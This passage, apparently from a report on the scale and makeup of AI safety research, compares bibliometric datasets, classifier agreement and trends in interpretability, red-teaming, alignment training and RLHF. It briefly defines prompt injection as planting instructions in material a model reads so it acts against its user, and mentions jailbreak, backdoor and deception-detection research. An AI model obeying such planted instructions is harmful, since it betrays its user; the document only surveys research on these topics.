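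The compilers try to include early work but say that they mostly capture research on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. They also miss much of the conference literature. The conference tracker lists 744 safety papers for 2025 from only three conferences, nearly as many as the review's 800 or so links to work of every kind. The compilers do not count AI papers unrelated to safety, so their lists cannot be used to calculate the share of AI papers that are about safety.

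## How much has safety research grown, and why do the totals disagree?

Unlike the annual reviews, the automated datasets also count all the AI papers from the same venues. All of these datasets show safety research growing quickly, but their totals range from about 2,000 papers to more than 50,000, and their growth rates differ just as widely.

### The growth figures

The two datasets with narrow definitions give similar numbers of safety papers relative to the papers they cover.

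| Year | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | Not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021 | 31 (0.7%) | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together (0.7%) |
| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | Included above |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | Not covered |

Both series rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers grew 3.7-fold in the tracker and 3.6-fold in Silva and Oduro's data. Researchers submit conference papers months before they appear, so the 2024 conferences were the first at which nearly all the papers could have been planned after the release of ChatGPT. The counts roughly doubled in 2025. The 999 papers for 2026 come from ICLR and ICML alone, and already exceed the 744 that all three conferences accepted in 2025.

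Part of the increase comes from larger conferences. The ten venues in Silva and Oduro's corpus accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold over the same period, so their share rose about 13-fold. Multiples like these also depend heavily on the starting year. The tracker's count for 2025 is 83 times its count for 2019 but 29 times its count for 2020.

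ETO, which uses a broad definition and a far larger corpus, reports totals for six-year periods. It first estimated about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, with annual output growing 315% over the period. For 2018–2023, it estimated about 45,000 articles and 312% growth, with an especially large jump in 2023. It put safety at about 2% of AI research both times.

For 2019–2024, ETO's country tables list 11,829 safety articles with an author from an American organisation, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI articles gives about 1.84 million, so safety would be about 3% of AI research. Both totals would be higher if ETO's percentages exclude articles with no recorded country.

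The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and 30,000 safety articles would be 2.5% of that. ETO has also revised its data between releases. In the older data, American organisations had 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500. They have fewer in the newer data, although the newer period has more safety articles overall. ETO says it has improved its records of authors' affiliations, which could explain the drop.

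Safety's share of AI research also rose within the six years covered by the average. Between 2017 and 2022, annual safety output roughly quadrupled while AI research as a whole more than doubled, so the share must have risen by somewhat less than a factor of two. ETO's large jump came in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences, but both may reflect the same increase because ETO dates a paper by its earliest version.

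*Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overlook deskilling and addiction as AI risks, includes another count of safety papers, covering NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers at these conferences) to over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%). This share was nine times the conference tracker's in 2022 but only twice the tracker's in 2025. The largest safety area in the count is "information hazards", a term that usually covers leaks of private or dangerous information. Silva and Oduro would class some of that work as ethics.

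### Why the totals differ so much

Safety research makes up about 3% of 1.84 million articles in ETO's latest figures and 3.1% of 69,290 in Silva and Oduro's. Because the shares are nearly equal, the size of the corpus accounts for almost all of the 26-fold difference between the totals.

The definition affects the share, but the two shares match because the difference in venues offsets the difference in definitions. ETO's definition is broader, but its corpus includes much applied research, such as nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine. Silva and Oduro's definition is narrower, but they apply it mostly to the machine-learning and language conferences, which they describe as hosting most peer-reviewed technical safety work. Their definition would probably give a share well below 3% in ETO's corpus.

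ETO named five notable clusters of safety research, and they show what its broad definition admits:

| ETO cluster | Subject | Likely class under Silva and Oduro's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with the examples a model learns from | Safety for large language models, reliability for narrow vision models |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Recognising inputs unlike the training data | Mostly reliability |
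| Explainable machine learning | Making a model's outputs understandable | Mostly reliability; ethics if the explanations are for people affected |
| Algorithmic fairness | Preventing unequal treatment of groups | Ethics |
| Gender bias | Differences in how a system treats or portrays men and women | Ethics |

ETO counts fairness research as safety research because it assumes that developers do not intend outcomes that a reasonable outsider would condemn. The designers of a credit-scoring system, for example, presumably do not want it to discriminate illegally, so research on preventing discrimination helps the system work as intended. ETO's definition also covers training for users and developers, and AI systems that can coordinate with people. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns readers who are mainly concerned with longer-term risks that its figures may describe a different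 body of research from the one they have in mind.

### The same papers under two definitions

Comparing two classifications of the same papers can separate the effect of the definition of safety research from the effect of the venues, which comparing totals from different corpora cannot do. Silva and Oduro searched their own data for the titles of papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept from venues in both corpora. They matched 4,317 of 5,446, and the table gives the class that the first stage of Silva and Oduro's classification had assigned to each.

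| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two datasets largely agree about ethics but not about safety. Roytburg and Miller's method labelled 1,882 papers as safety, but Silva and Oduro classed only about 510 of those as safety. Silva and Oduro's second stage may later have removed some of the 510.

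The 31.0% falls in reliability because Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification, while Silva and Oduro put most of that work in a separate class. Anyone who prefers the broader definition could add the two classes together, raising the overlap to 58.3%.

The 32.1% in general machine learning is harder to attribute to definitions. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. Conservative reinforcement learning usually means training a system to be cautious about actions its data do not cover, often just to improve its performance. If most of the roughly 600 papers in this group are like that, they would not be safety research under most definitions. But Roytburg and Miller's language model had classified them as mainly about safety, and the comparison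 does not show which model was right.

A broadly defined dataset can also miss papers that a narrower one would include. Silva and Oduro's first stage classified 3,172 papers as safety, but only about 680 of them are among the matched papers. Some of the others appeared at NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, which Roytburg and Miller could not include, and some may have failed to match by title. Many others must have failed one of Roytburg and Miller's two filters. Their dataset has 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, not far from Silva and Oduro's final 2,182, but the two sets of papers are largely different.

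### How reliable are the labels?

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running samples of papers through a second language model, Gemma 4, with the same prompts. Two models will agree on some papers by luck, especially if both give most papers the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the models agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

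| Decision | What it affects | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as ethics or safety, or drop | Which papers reach the second stage | 98% | 0.89 |
| Safety or ethics is more than a side note | The final number of papers | 85% | 0.46 |
| Subdomain group | Topic shares | 85% | 0.83 |

The last two rows have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. At the centrality gate, which drops papers that treat safety or ethics as a side note, the study's model kept 77% of papers and the second model kept about nine in ten, judging by the figures. Two models this lenient would agree on about 72% of papers by chance. They agreed on 85%, which is 13 percentage points above chance out of a possible 28, giving a kappa of 0.46. For subdomain groups there are many possible labels, so chance agreement is only around 10% and the same 85% is much better evidence of real agreement.

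Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that avoids this problem, is 0.79 for the gate. Even so, the total number of safety papers depends on the least certain label. The division into topics is better supported, although the 0.83 covers ethics groups as well as safety groups and doesn't measure confusion between subdomains in the same group, such as red-teaming and adversarial robustness.

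One of the two researchers then read the titles and abstracts behind 131 disagreements between the models. The researcher sided with the study's labels in 96 cases (73%), including 29 of the 34 about the gate. On the 30 disagreements about the first screen, the researcher sided with the study's model only 12 times. In the other 18, the model had kept papers the researcher would have dropped, such as papers about statistical bias. The screen was designed to tolerate errors of this kind. The check was limited mainly because only one person did it and because it could not detect papers that both models had misclassified in the same way.

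Roytburg and Miller also checked their language-model filter by hand. Two annotators reviewed 120 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 111. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, so this appears to be raw agreement, not corrected for chance.

Both datasets did fairly well in their own tests but still disagreed about nearly three-quarters of the matched safety papers. These tests measure how consistently a model applies a given definition, so they cannot show which definition is better.

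### Which growth claims survive a change of definition?

Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole under every definition used here. The trend is strongest in the narrow conference series, but *Brainrot* also finds that safety's share is rising, and ETO's figures imply the same for the wider literature. In all nine countries in both of ETO's main country tables, safety articles grew faster than AI articles between 2019 and 2024.

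Some further support comes from a study that did not begin with a definition of safety. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences into over 300 topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Topics on safety and robustness had the steepest growth curves. The corpus includes computer-vision conferences, which the narrow datasets leave out. But a language model named the topics afterwards, so its judgement affected which ones counted as safety. The 2025 data are also incomplete, with 18,145 papers against 25,538 for 2024.

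Growth in safety research also accelerated around 2023 and 2024 under both broad and narrow definitions. The exact size of the acceleration is less certain because the two series that measure it year by year at conferences are not fully independent: they overlap in venues and use classifiers from the same family.

The large growth multiples shrink when papers are counted more broadly. Silva and Oduro argue that a lenient first screen did not create their trend, because the share of papers passing it stayed about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. That gap leaves the rise in percentage points almost unchanged but greatly reduces the multiple. Adding 1.5 points to each end turns a 13-fold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a roughly fourfold one, from 2.0% to 7.9%. Much of the 13-fold increase therefore depends on the centrality gate. In *Brainrot*'s broader count, the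 share rose by only about a third between 2022 and 2025.

Whether safety research has kept pace with generative AI also depends on how safety research is defined. In *Brainrot*'s count, papers on generative AI rose about tenfold between 2022 and 2025, from roughly 900 to 9,000, while safety papers rose a little more than threefold. The conference tracker's narrower count of safety papers rose 15-fold over the same years. The difference probably arose partly because researchers switched to studying the kinds of model that a narrow definition covers.

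The claim that safety research has overtaken AI ethics research also depends on which papers are counted. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, and slightly different inclusion criteria could reverse that gap of 69. Safety's lead is much clearer at the machine-learning and language conferences, with 1,255 papers to 836. Ethics research grew too, from 318 papers in 2020, and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of all accepted papers, while safety research grew from almost nothing.

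From 2020 to 2025, Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, 4,226 to 2,182. Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly, found almost equal numbers, with 2,959 papers containing only ethics keywords and 2,874 containing only safety keywords. For 2025, their count leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest venues for safety papers, so under a broad definition safety may have passed ethics before 2025.

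## Has interpretability gained or lost ground since 2023?

Interpretability is the largest topic in both of the conference datasets that sort safety papers in detail. It accounts for 761 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data (35%) and 657 of the 2,328 in the conference tracker (28%). The two datasets seem to show opposite trends. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share of safety papers on understanding models fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

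The pooled totals show little about the trend because most of the papers in them are recent. Papers from 2024 or later make up 85% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 91% of the tracker's, so the 35% and 28% are close to averages for the last two or three years.

### A smaller share of a much larger field

Silva and Oduro's shares of 55.9% and 32.5% cover two topics together, interpretability and monitoring (checking models for signs of trouble while they run). Monitoring accounts for 18 of the group's 779 papers, so the shares are close to those for interpretability alone. Multiplying each share by that year's number of safety papers gives the group's counts for 2020 and 2025. Subtracting both counts from 779 gives the count for the years between.

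| Period | All safety papers | Interpretability and monitoring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 19 | 55.9% |
| 2021–2024 | 866 | 343 | 39.6% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 417 | 32.5% |

Interpretability's share of AI safety papers fell between 2020 and 2025 because other topics grew faster. The number of interpretability papers rose 22-fold, while all other safety papers rose 58-fold, from 15 to 865. Red-teaming and alignment training accounted for much of that growth.

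About 16 of the 23 percentage points were lost between 2020 and the 2021–2024 average, but the 2020 share is based on only 34 papers. Silva and Oduro use Wilson intervals, which estimate how far a percentage could vary by chance given the number of papers. For 19 papers out of 34, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 71%, so its lower end is about equal to the 2021–2024 average. The later fall, from 39.6% to 32.5%, is smaller but better supported because it compares 866 papers with 1,282.

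It is harder to say how much of the later fall happened after 2023, since two-thirds of the papers in the 2021–2024 block are from 2024. If the share was still 56% in 2021–2023, it must have been about 32% in 2024, and it did not fall further in 2025. If it was already 40% in 2021–2023, it was about 39% in 2024, and nearly all of the later fall came in 2025. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels once the paper is accepted, which would settle the question. Until then, their totals only place the group's share of the 2,022 safety papers from 2023 to 2025 between 31% and 38%, since the group has 760 papers after 2020, of which at most 126 can be from 2021 and 2022.

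### Overtaking robustness without necessarily gaining share

The tracker's result concerns rank and reveals little about share, because a topic can move from second place to first while its share falls, if the previous leader's share falls further. Each paper has one topic, and interpretability ranked behind robustness from 2020 to 2022, so it accounted for at most 52 of that period's 105 safety papers, or just under half. The tracker lists 657 interpretability papers in total. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were on interpretability, at least 596 of the 657 date from 2023 or later. Interpretability therefore accounts for 27% to 30% of the 2,214 safety papers from 2023 to 2026, where the upper figure assumes that all 657 are from those years.

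Before 2023, interpretability's share in the tracker could have been anything up to about half. The overtaking could therefore have happened whether that share rose, fell or stayed the same, so the two projects may not disagree about the trend.

Silva and Oduro's data and the tracker's seem to disagree about which topic led at the start. For 2020, Silva and Oduro have 19 papers on interpretability and monitoring and only about six on robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations combined. In the tracker's data, robustness led over 2020–2022. Missing papers probably don't explain the difference, since both corpora contain exactly 3,669 papers from the three shared conferences in 2020. More likely, the two projects labelled the same papers differently, or many of Silva and Oduro's early interpretability papers came from the other venues in their corpus.

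### How the boundaries could produce the conflict

Silva and Oduro's scope rules raise interpretability's share of papers in the early years, because they include interpretability research on toy models but exclude robustness research on narrow vision models. The tracker's classifier seems to have let in more of the early robustness research. It labelled 298 papers from three conferences as adversarial robustness, compared with 127 from ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's dataset. Part of that gap arises because the tracker includes 2026 and the two projects draw the line between robustness and red-teaming differently. Robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of safety papers in each dataset.

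A hypothetical example shows how one such rule can reverse a trend. Suppose two projects start from the same papers and differ only in whether they count work on the robustness of image models as safety research.

| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability papers | 12 | 400 |
| Papers on the robustness of image models | 30 | 60 |
| Other safety papers | 6 | 740 |
| Interpretability share if image robustness is left out | 67% | 35% |
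| Interpretability share if image robustness is included | 25% | 33% |

The first project would find that interpretability's share had halved, and the second that it had risen by a third. The rule changes the early year's share far more because image robustness made up most of the field then.

The boundary between interpretability and explainable AI could have an effect in the same direction. Explainable AI, which often explains individual decisions after the fact, overlaps with interpretability. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers working on transparency and safety researchers working on interpretability are both responding to the opacity of models. Silva and Oduro's model classed as safety only 19% of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had categorised as explainability.

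There are so few early papers that a slightly different boundary between classes would change the trend. If ten of the group's 19 papers from 2020 had been put in the reliability class, the group's share that year would have been 9 out of 24, or 38%, and most of the fall since 2020 would disappear. The tracker's model may have put more of the early papers in its own reliability class.

The choice of venues may also have contributed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 that used probing, or training a small classifier on a network's internal signals to see what information they contain. Much of this work was about language, and more followed after Google released its language model BERT. Silva and Oduro's corpus includes 1,529 papers from the language conferences ACL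 and EMNLP in 2020, but the tracker covers neither conference.

Silva and Oduro's rules are documented, but the claim that these differences caused the conflict is an inference. Testing it would require comparing the two projects' labels for the same papers from 2020 to 2022. The tracker's labels are already public.

A count that doesn't depend on any definition of safety supports the tracker's claim that interpretability gained on robustness. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) traced keywords in 80,814 main-track papers from ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer-vision conference CVPR between 2017 and 2025. They used a program to extract the most representative phrases from titles and authors' keyword lists and merge variants of the same term. At its peak after 2022, "interpretability" was a keyword in 4.4 times as many papers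 as in 2022, while the total number of papers rose at most 2.3-fold. Robustness grew only modestly and became less prominent relative to other topics. Interpretability was therefore gaining ground on robustness across AI research as a whole, regardless of which was larger among safety papers in 2020.

### Keyword counts since 2023

Keyword counts also give yearly figures for mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which researchers try to work out the computations inside a network. The table compares the arXiv proxy for this branch with the combined arXiv query for safety research and with Khanbayov and Kurban's conference counts. The proxy also matches "sparse autoencoders" and "probing".

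| Year | arXiv: mechanistic interpretability | arXiv: all safety | First as a percentage of second | Five conferences: mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% | – |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% | 13 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% | 27 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% | 100 |

The arXiv proxy was 34 in 2020 and grew 19-fold in five years. The percentages are only a rough guide to topic shares, because a paper can match the interpretability query without containing any of the phrases in the safety query. They suggest that interpretability lost ground when the field expanded in 2023 and 2024, then recovered much of it in 2025. The trend is therefore a decline if measured from 2021 but a rise if measured from 2023.

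Mechanistic interpretability roughly kept pace with safety research from 2023 to 2025. The number of papers on it at the five conferences rose 7.7-fold over those two years, and 3.7-fold in 2025 alone. Safety papers rose 7.4-fold over the same two years in the conference tracker and eightfold in Silva and Oduro's data, while papers on language models rose 3.9-fold. But there were only 13 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2023, so a few more or fewer that year would change the 7.7-fold figure considerably.

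The term "mechanistic interpretability" also covers only part of the topic, since most interpretability papers apparently do not have it among their main keywords. Silva and Oduro found about 417 papers on interpretability and monitoring in 2025, in a corpus that includes four of Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences.

Some of the growth in the keyword counts is probably relabelling. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in language processing, computer vision and other areas studied the internals of networks separately, then came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Much of the earlier work would now count as part of the field, but a search for the current term would miss it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same problem with its search of Web of Science. Many researchers working on related topics did not use the name, and searching for "mechanistic"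 explanations also brought in papers unrelated to AI. "Explainable AI" was by far the most common of the broader terms tried.

Khanbayov and Kurban project that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027 at the five conferences they studied. They also tested a set of warning signs for topics about to surge, and the results give reason for caution. Applied to 2022, the signs flagged 71 topics, of which only 19 went on to at least triple. The signs also missed the broader keyword "interpretability", which more than tripled, because they applied only to new topics.

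All these counts show that interpretability research has grown several-fold since 2023, and it has remained the largest single topic in both detailed conference datasets. It accounts for between 27% and 38% of narrowly defined safety papers at conferences since 2023, depending on the dataset. It is unclear whether that share rose or fell within the period. Silva and Oduro's totals suggest that it fell at some point before 2025, and the arXiv figures suggest that it recovered during that year.

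### Changes within interpretability

Classifying each paper by a single topic misses some uses of interpretability methods. Silva and Oduro recorded each safety paper's methods separately from its main topic, and found that 37.6% of the papers, or about 820, analysed models' internals. Only 761 had interpretability as their main topic, so at least about 59 papers on other topics also analysed internals. The number is higher if some interpretability papers did not. If researchers increasingly use these methods to detect deception or test safeguards, interpretability could become more widely used while its share of main topics falls.

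Many researchers have discussed a shift from trying to explain models completely to using partial knowledge of their internals for practical tasks. Barez and colleagues list "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability among six orientations in current research. In the first, researchers seek a complete account of how a model works, while in the second they judge methods by how well they perform on tasks relevant to safety.

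Arb Research's 2025 review, which covers one year, has 202 listings under 14 agendas on its page on *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*. The agendas fall into four rough groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Agendas | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| Taking models apart | Sparse coding (44), reverse engineering (33), causal abstractions (3) | 80 |
| Detecting or changing behaviour | Activation engineering (15), monitoring concepts (11), lie and deception detectors (11), extracting latent knowledge (9), pragmatic interpretability (3) | 49 |
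| Explaining how training shapes models | Learning dynamics (14), data attribution (12), model diffing (9) | 35 |
| Other | Representation structure (13), human inductive biases (6), other interpretability (19) | 38 |

Reverse-engineering models was still the largest group of work in 2025, and sparse coding alone had more listings than any other agenda. Only three items are listed under "pragmatic interpretability", but that count understates applied work because the review's description of the agenda includes steering and probing, which also appear elsewhere on the page. The review calls this section "not very conceptually clean". The review's categories also changed from earlier editions, so it cannot show whether applied work was gaining.

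The evidence of a shift away from sparse autoencoders is therefore qualitative. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that they were giving the method lower priority, but work on it has continued elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method, including applications to document search, text classification and control of models' behaviour. These studies increasingly make it possible to ask directly whether a sparse autoencoder works better than a simpler method.

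Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results so far. One benchmark in the survey tested ways of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which shifts the model's internal signals by the average difference between languages, scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the gap may not be due to the sparse autoencoder itself. In text classification, sparse autoencoders did well against a basic comparison method, but their advantage shrank against a stronger one.

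## Have robustness, red-teaming and alignment training become the bulk of the field?

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell after 2020 mainly because research on attacking, defending and training language models grew faster. Silva and Oduro divide most of this research into robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling, which together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. They describe the change as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them.

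The evidence for this rise is stronger than for interpretability's fall, although both trends start from the same 34 papers. The 18% is six of those papers, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 34%. The groups' totals imply that they made up about half of the 866 safety papers from 2021 to 2024, well above that interval. Across 2023 to 2025, their share must lie between 53% and 59%.

### What the three groups contain

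| Group | Topics | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and defence | Red-teaming (422), adversarial robustness (127) | 549 |
| Capability control | Alignment training (398) | 398 |
| Threat modelling | Safeguards (124), evaluations and related topics (135) | 259 |

The group names don't describe their contents well. The capability control group consists entirely of alignment training, and "constraining" describes only part of that work, since training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful. Nearly half of the threat-modelling group is about safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers. The rest of that group is mostly evaluations, with a few papers on subjects such as deception by models.

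Without those 135 papers, the groups' share of all safety papers from 2020 to 2025 drops from 55% to 49%. Red-teaming, alignment training and adversarial robustness alone account for 43%. The conference tracker gives similar totals but divides them differently.

| Topic | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) | Three conferences, 2019–2026 (tracker) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
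| Adversarial robustness | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| All four | 1,071 (49%) | 1,240 (53%) |

The first dataset has more than three times as many red-teaming papers as robustness papers, while the tracker has slightly fewer red-teaming than robustness papers. The two topics overlap. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), a list of research topics posted on LessWrong, puts jailbreaks under "adversarial attacks and defenses", whereas Arb Research's review lists many of them under red-teaming. The topics' combined share, 25% in both datasets, is more reliable than the separate counts.

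Under a narrow definition of safety, these four topics make up about half of the conference literature. Whether that share has grown depends on how researchers classify older robustness work.

### From image classifiers to language models

Toner and Acharya counted work on both accidental failures and deliberate attacks as robustness research, but adversarial examples dominated the work they found, and image classifiers were the usual test case. By 2025, much of the research on attacks and defences concerned language models.

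The two kinds of research also measure failure differently. With an image classifier, researchers can state exactly how much an attacker may alter a picture, and they know the correct label, so a program can count how often the classifier gets it wrong. With a chatbot, there is no natural limit on what a user may write and often no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

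*Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning, argues that the move to language models made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. It also notes that many leading models are available only through their developers' interfaces. Developers may change these models as new attacks appear, so other researchers cannot always repeat a test on the same model.

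Silva and Oduro exclude robustness research on narrow vision models, which greatly lowers the starting point of their trend. If they had counted 36 more robustness papers as safety research in 2020, out of the 6,946 in their corpus that year, the three groups' share would already have been 60%. There were almost certainly more than 36 such papers, since Toner and Acharya found thousands on adversarial examples. Counting vision papers in every year would also raise the 2025 share, but by much less, because there were 1,282 safety papers that year.

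The rise from 18% to 60% therefore shows how quickly research on language models came to dominate narrowly defined safety research. It does not show that researchers were less interested in attacks and defences in the early years, when adversarial robustness was the leading topic in the tracker.

Research on adversarial examples has also continued on a large scale. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, kept a list of arXiv papers on the subject. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. Researchers at Waseda trained a classifier on the list and used it to continue Carlini's work. By 1 September 2026 they had added 2,806 papers, about a fifth of the original total.

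The classifier keeps any paper it scores at 40% or more, so some entries may not belong. Recent entries include papers on traffic sign recognition and on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. A narrow definition of safety would exclude many of these papers, so adversarial robustness could be a large subject even if it makes up a small share of safety papers.

### Counts of jailbreak and prompt-injection papers

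Papers on attacks against language models should be easier to count because these attacks have their own vocabulary. The two most common terms are "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 papers on jailbreaks and 39 on prompt injection, dated from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 1 November 2024. These counts are probably too low, because the study took most of its papers from four reading lists that other researchers maintain, and it left out surveys.

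They used reading lists because a database search had returned too many irrelevant papers. A Semantic Scholar search for hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods, returned about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the subject only as background. Chu and colleagues also cite a Semantic Scholar count of nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models over the same two years. Many of those may also mention safety only in passing.

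The yearly figures in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) come from a similarly broad search of five databases.

| Year | Publications found |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 376 |
| 2023 | 569 |
| 2024 | 2,043 |
| 2025 | 1,352 |

The search terms include "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", but also "hate speech detection", "privacy violation" and "profanity", so the totals cover far more than red-teaming. The large increase in 2024 matches the conference data. The fall in 2025 is probably not real, because the review appeared in February 2026, when the databases may not yet have indexed all of that year's papers. The review also reports a consistent rise in all five databases, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of a third in the total.

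*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of papers on the limitations of language models from January 2022 to March 2025, gives better evidence of a shift. The researchers filtered about 250,000 papers by keyword, used a language model to pick out those that discussed limitations in some depth, and grouped these by similarity. Security risks, including jailbreaks and backdoors, made up 15.9% of the 12,261 arXiv papers, or about 1,950. Only social bias was a larger topic, at 16.8%.

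Security and alignment both gained share on arXiv over the period. All the papers concern language models, so researchers switching from image classifiers cannot explain the gain. However, Kostikova and colleagues found that the mix of topics stayed fairly stable through 2024 at the conferences they studied, which were mainly language-processing venues, along with ICLR. The growing interest in attacks may therefore have been stronger in preprints, or in parts of AI research that publish elsewhere.

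### How RLHF became ordinary machine learning

Another reason alignment training is hard to count is that its best-known method, RLHF, is now a standard part of building a chatbot. Toner and Acharya treated reward learning as one of three areas of safety research, but developers now routinely use RLHF and related methods to make their models more helpful as well as safer.

The genealogy's arXiv query for RLHF also covers reward models and preference optimization, a family of methods that train a model on people's choices between answers. The table compares this query with the genealogy's combined query for safety research.

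| Year | RLHF and related methods | All safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

The RLHF count rose 71-fold in four years, while the safety count rose 11-fold. Nearly all of the difference arose by 2024, and both counts grew by about three-quarters in 2025. As with interpretability, dividing the RLHF count by the safety count does not give RLHF's true share of safety research.

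The genealogy concludes that RLHF dropped out of safety discussions because it had succeeded. The counts alone can't establish this, since they would look the same if thousands of safety researchers had taken up the method. Xue and colleagues provide some independent support. In their grouping of conference papers, "preference alignment" had passed 200 papers a year by 2025. They discuss it with reasoning and long documents as a fast-growing topic in language-model research, separately from safety and robustness.

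Some researchers still count RLHF as safety research, and the 2025 taxonomy on LessWrong lists it as an example of alignment work. Whether it is counted affects every other topic's share. The table shows Silva and Oduro's figures recalculated in two ways, first without alignment training and then with a hypothetical 600 more papers on preference training.

| Treatment of alignment training | Safety papers | Interpretability | Red-teaming | Alignment training |
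|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1,784 | 43% | 24% | – |
| As Silva and Oduro counted it | 2,182 | 35% | 19% | 18% |
| With 600 more papers | 2,782 | 27% | 15% | 36% |

Alignment training would have been the largest topic if it had included 364 more papers, which is about half a percent of the papers that Silva and Oduro did not count as safety research.

Researchers can use preference optimization to stop a model from giving dangerous advice or to improve its mathematics. Silva and Oduro's classifier has to infer the purpose from the abstract, where authors have less reason to mention safety as a method becomes routine. Alignment training could therefore lose share in such a dataset even if researchers were doing more of it.

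### What evidence safety papers use

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence described in each abstract. A paper can have several labels.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Designing attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Auditing a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
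| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Automated metrics are scores that a program can calculate, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers study people. Other papers may still involve people, because the coding scheme has a separate label for human evaluation, in which people rate a model's outputs. The scheme would also miss a small user study left out of the abstract.

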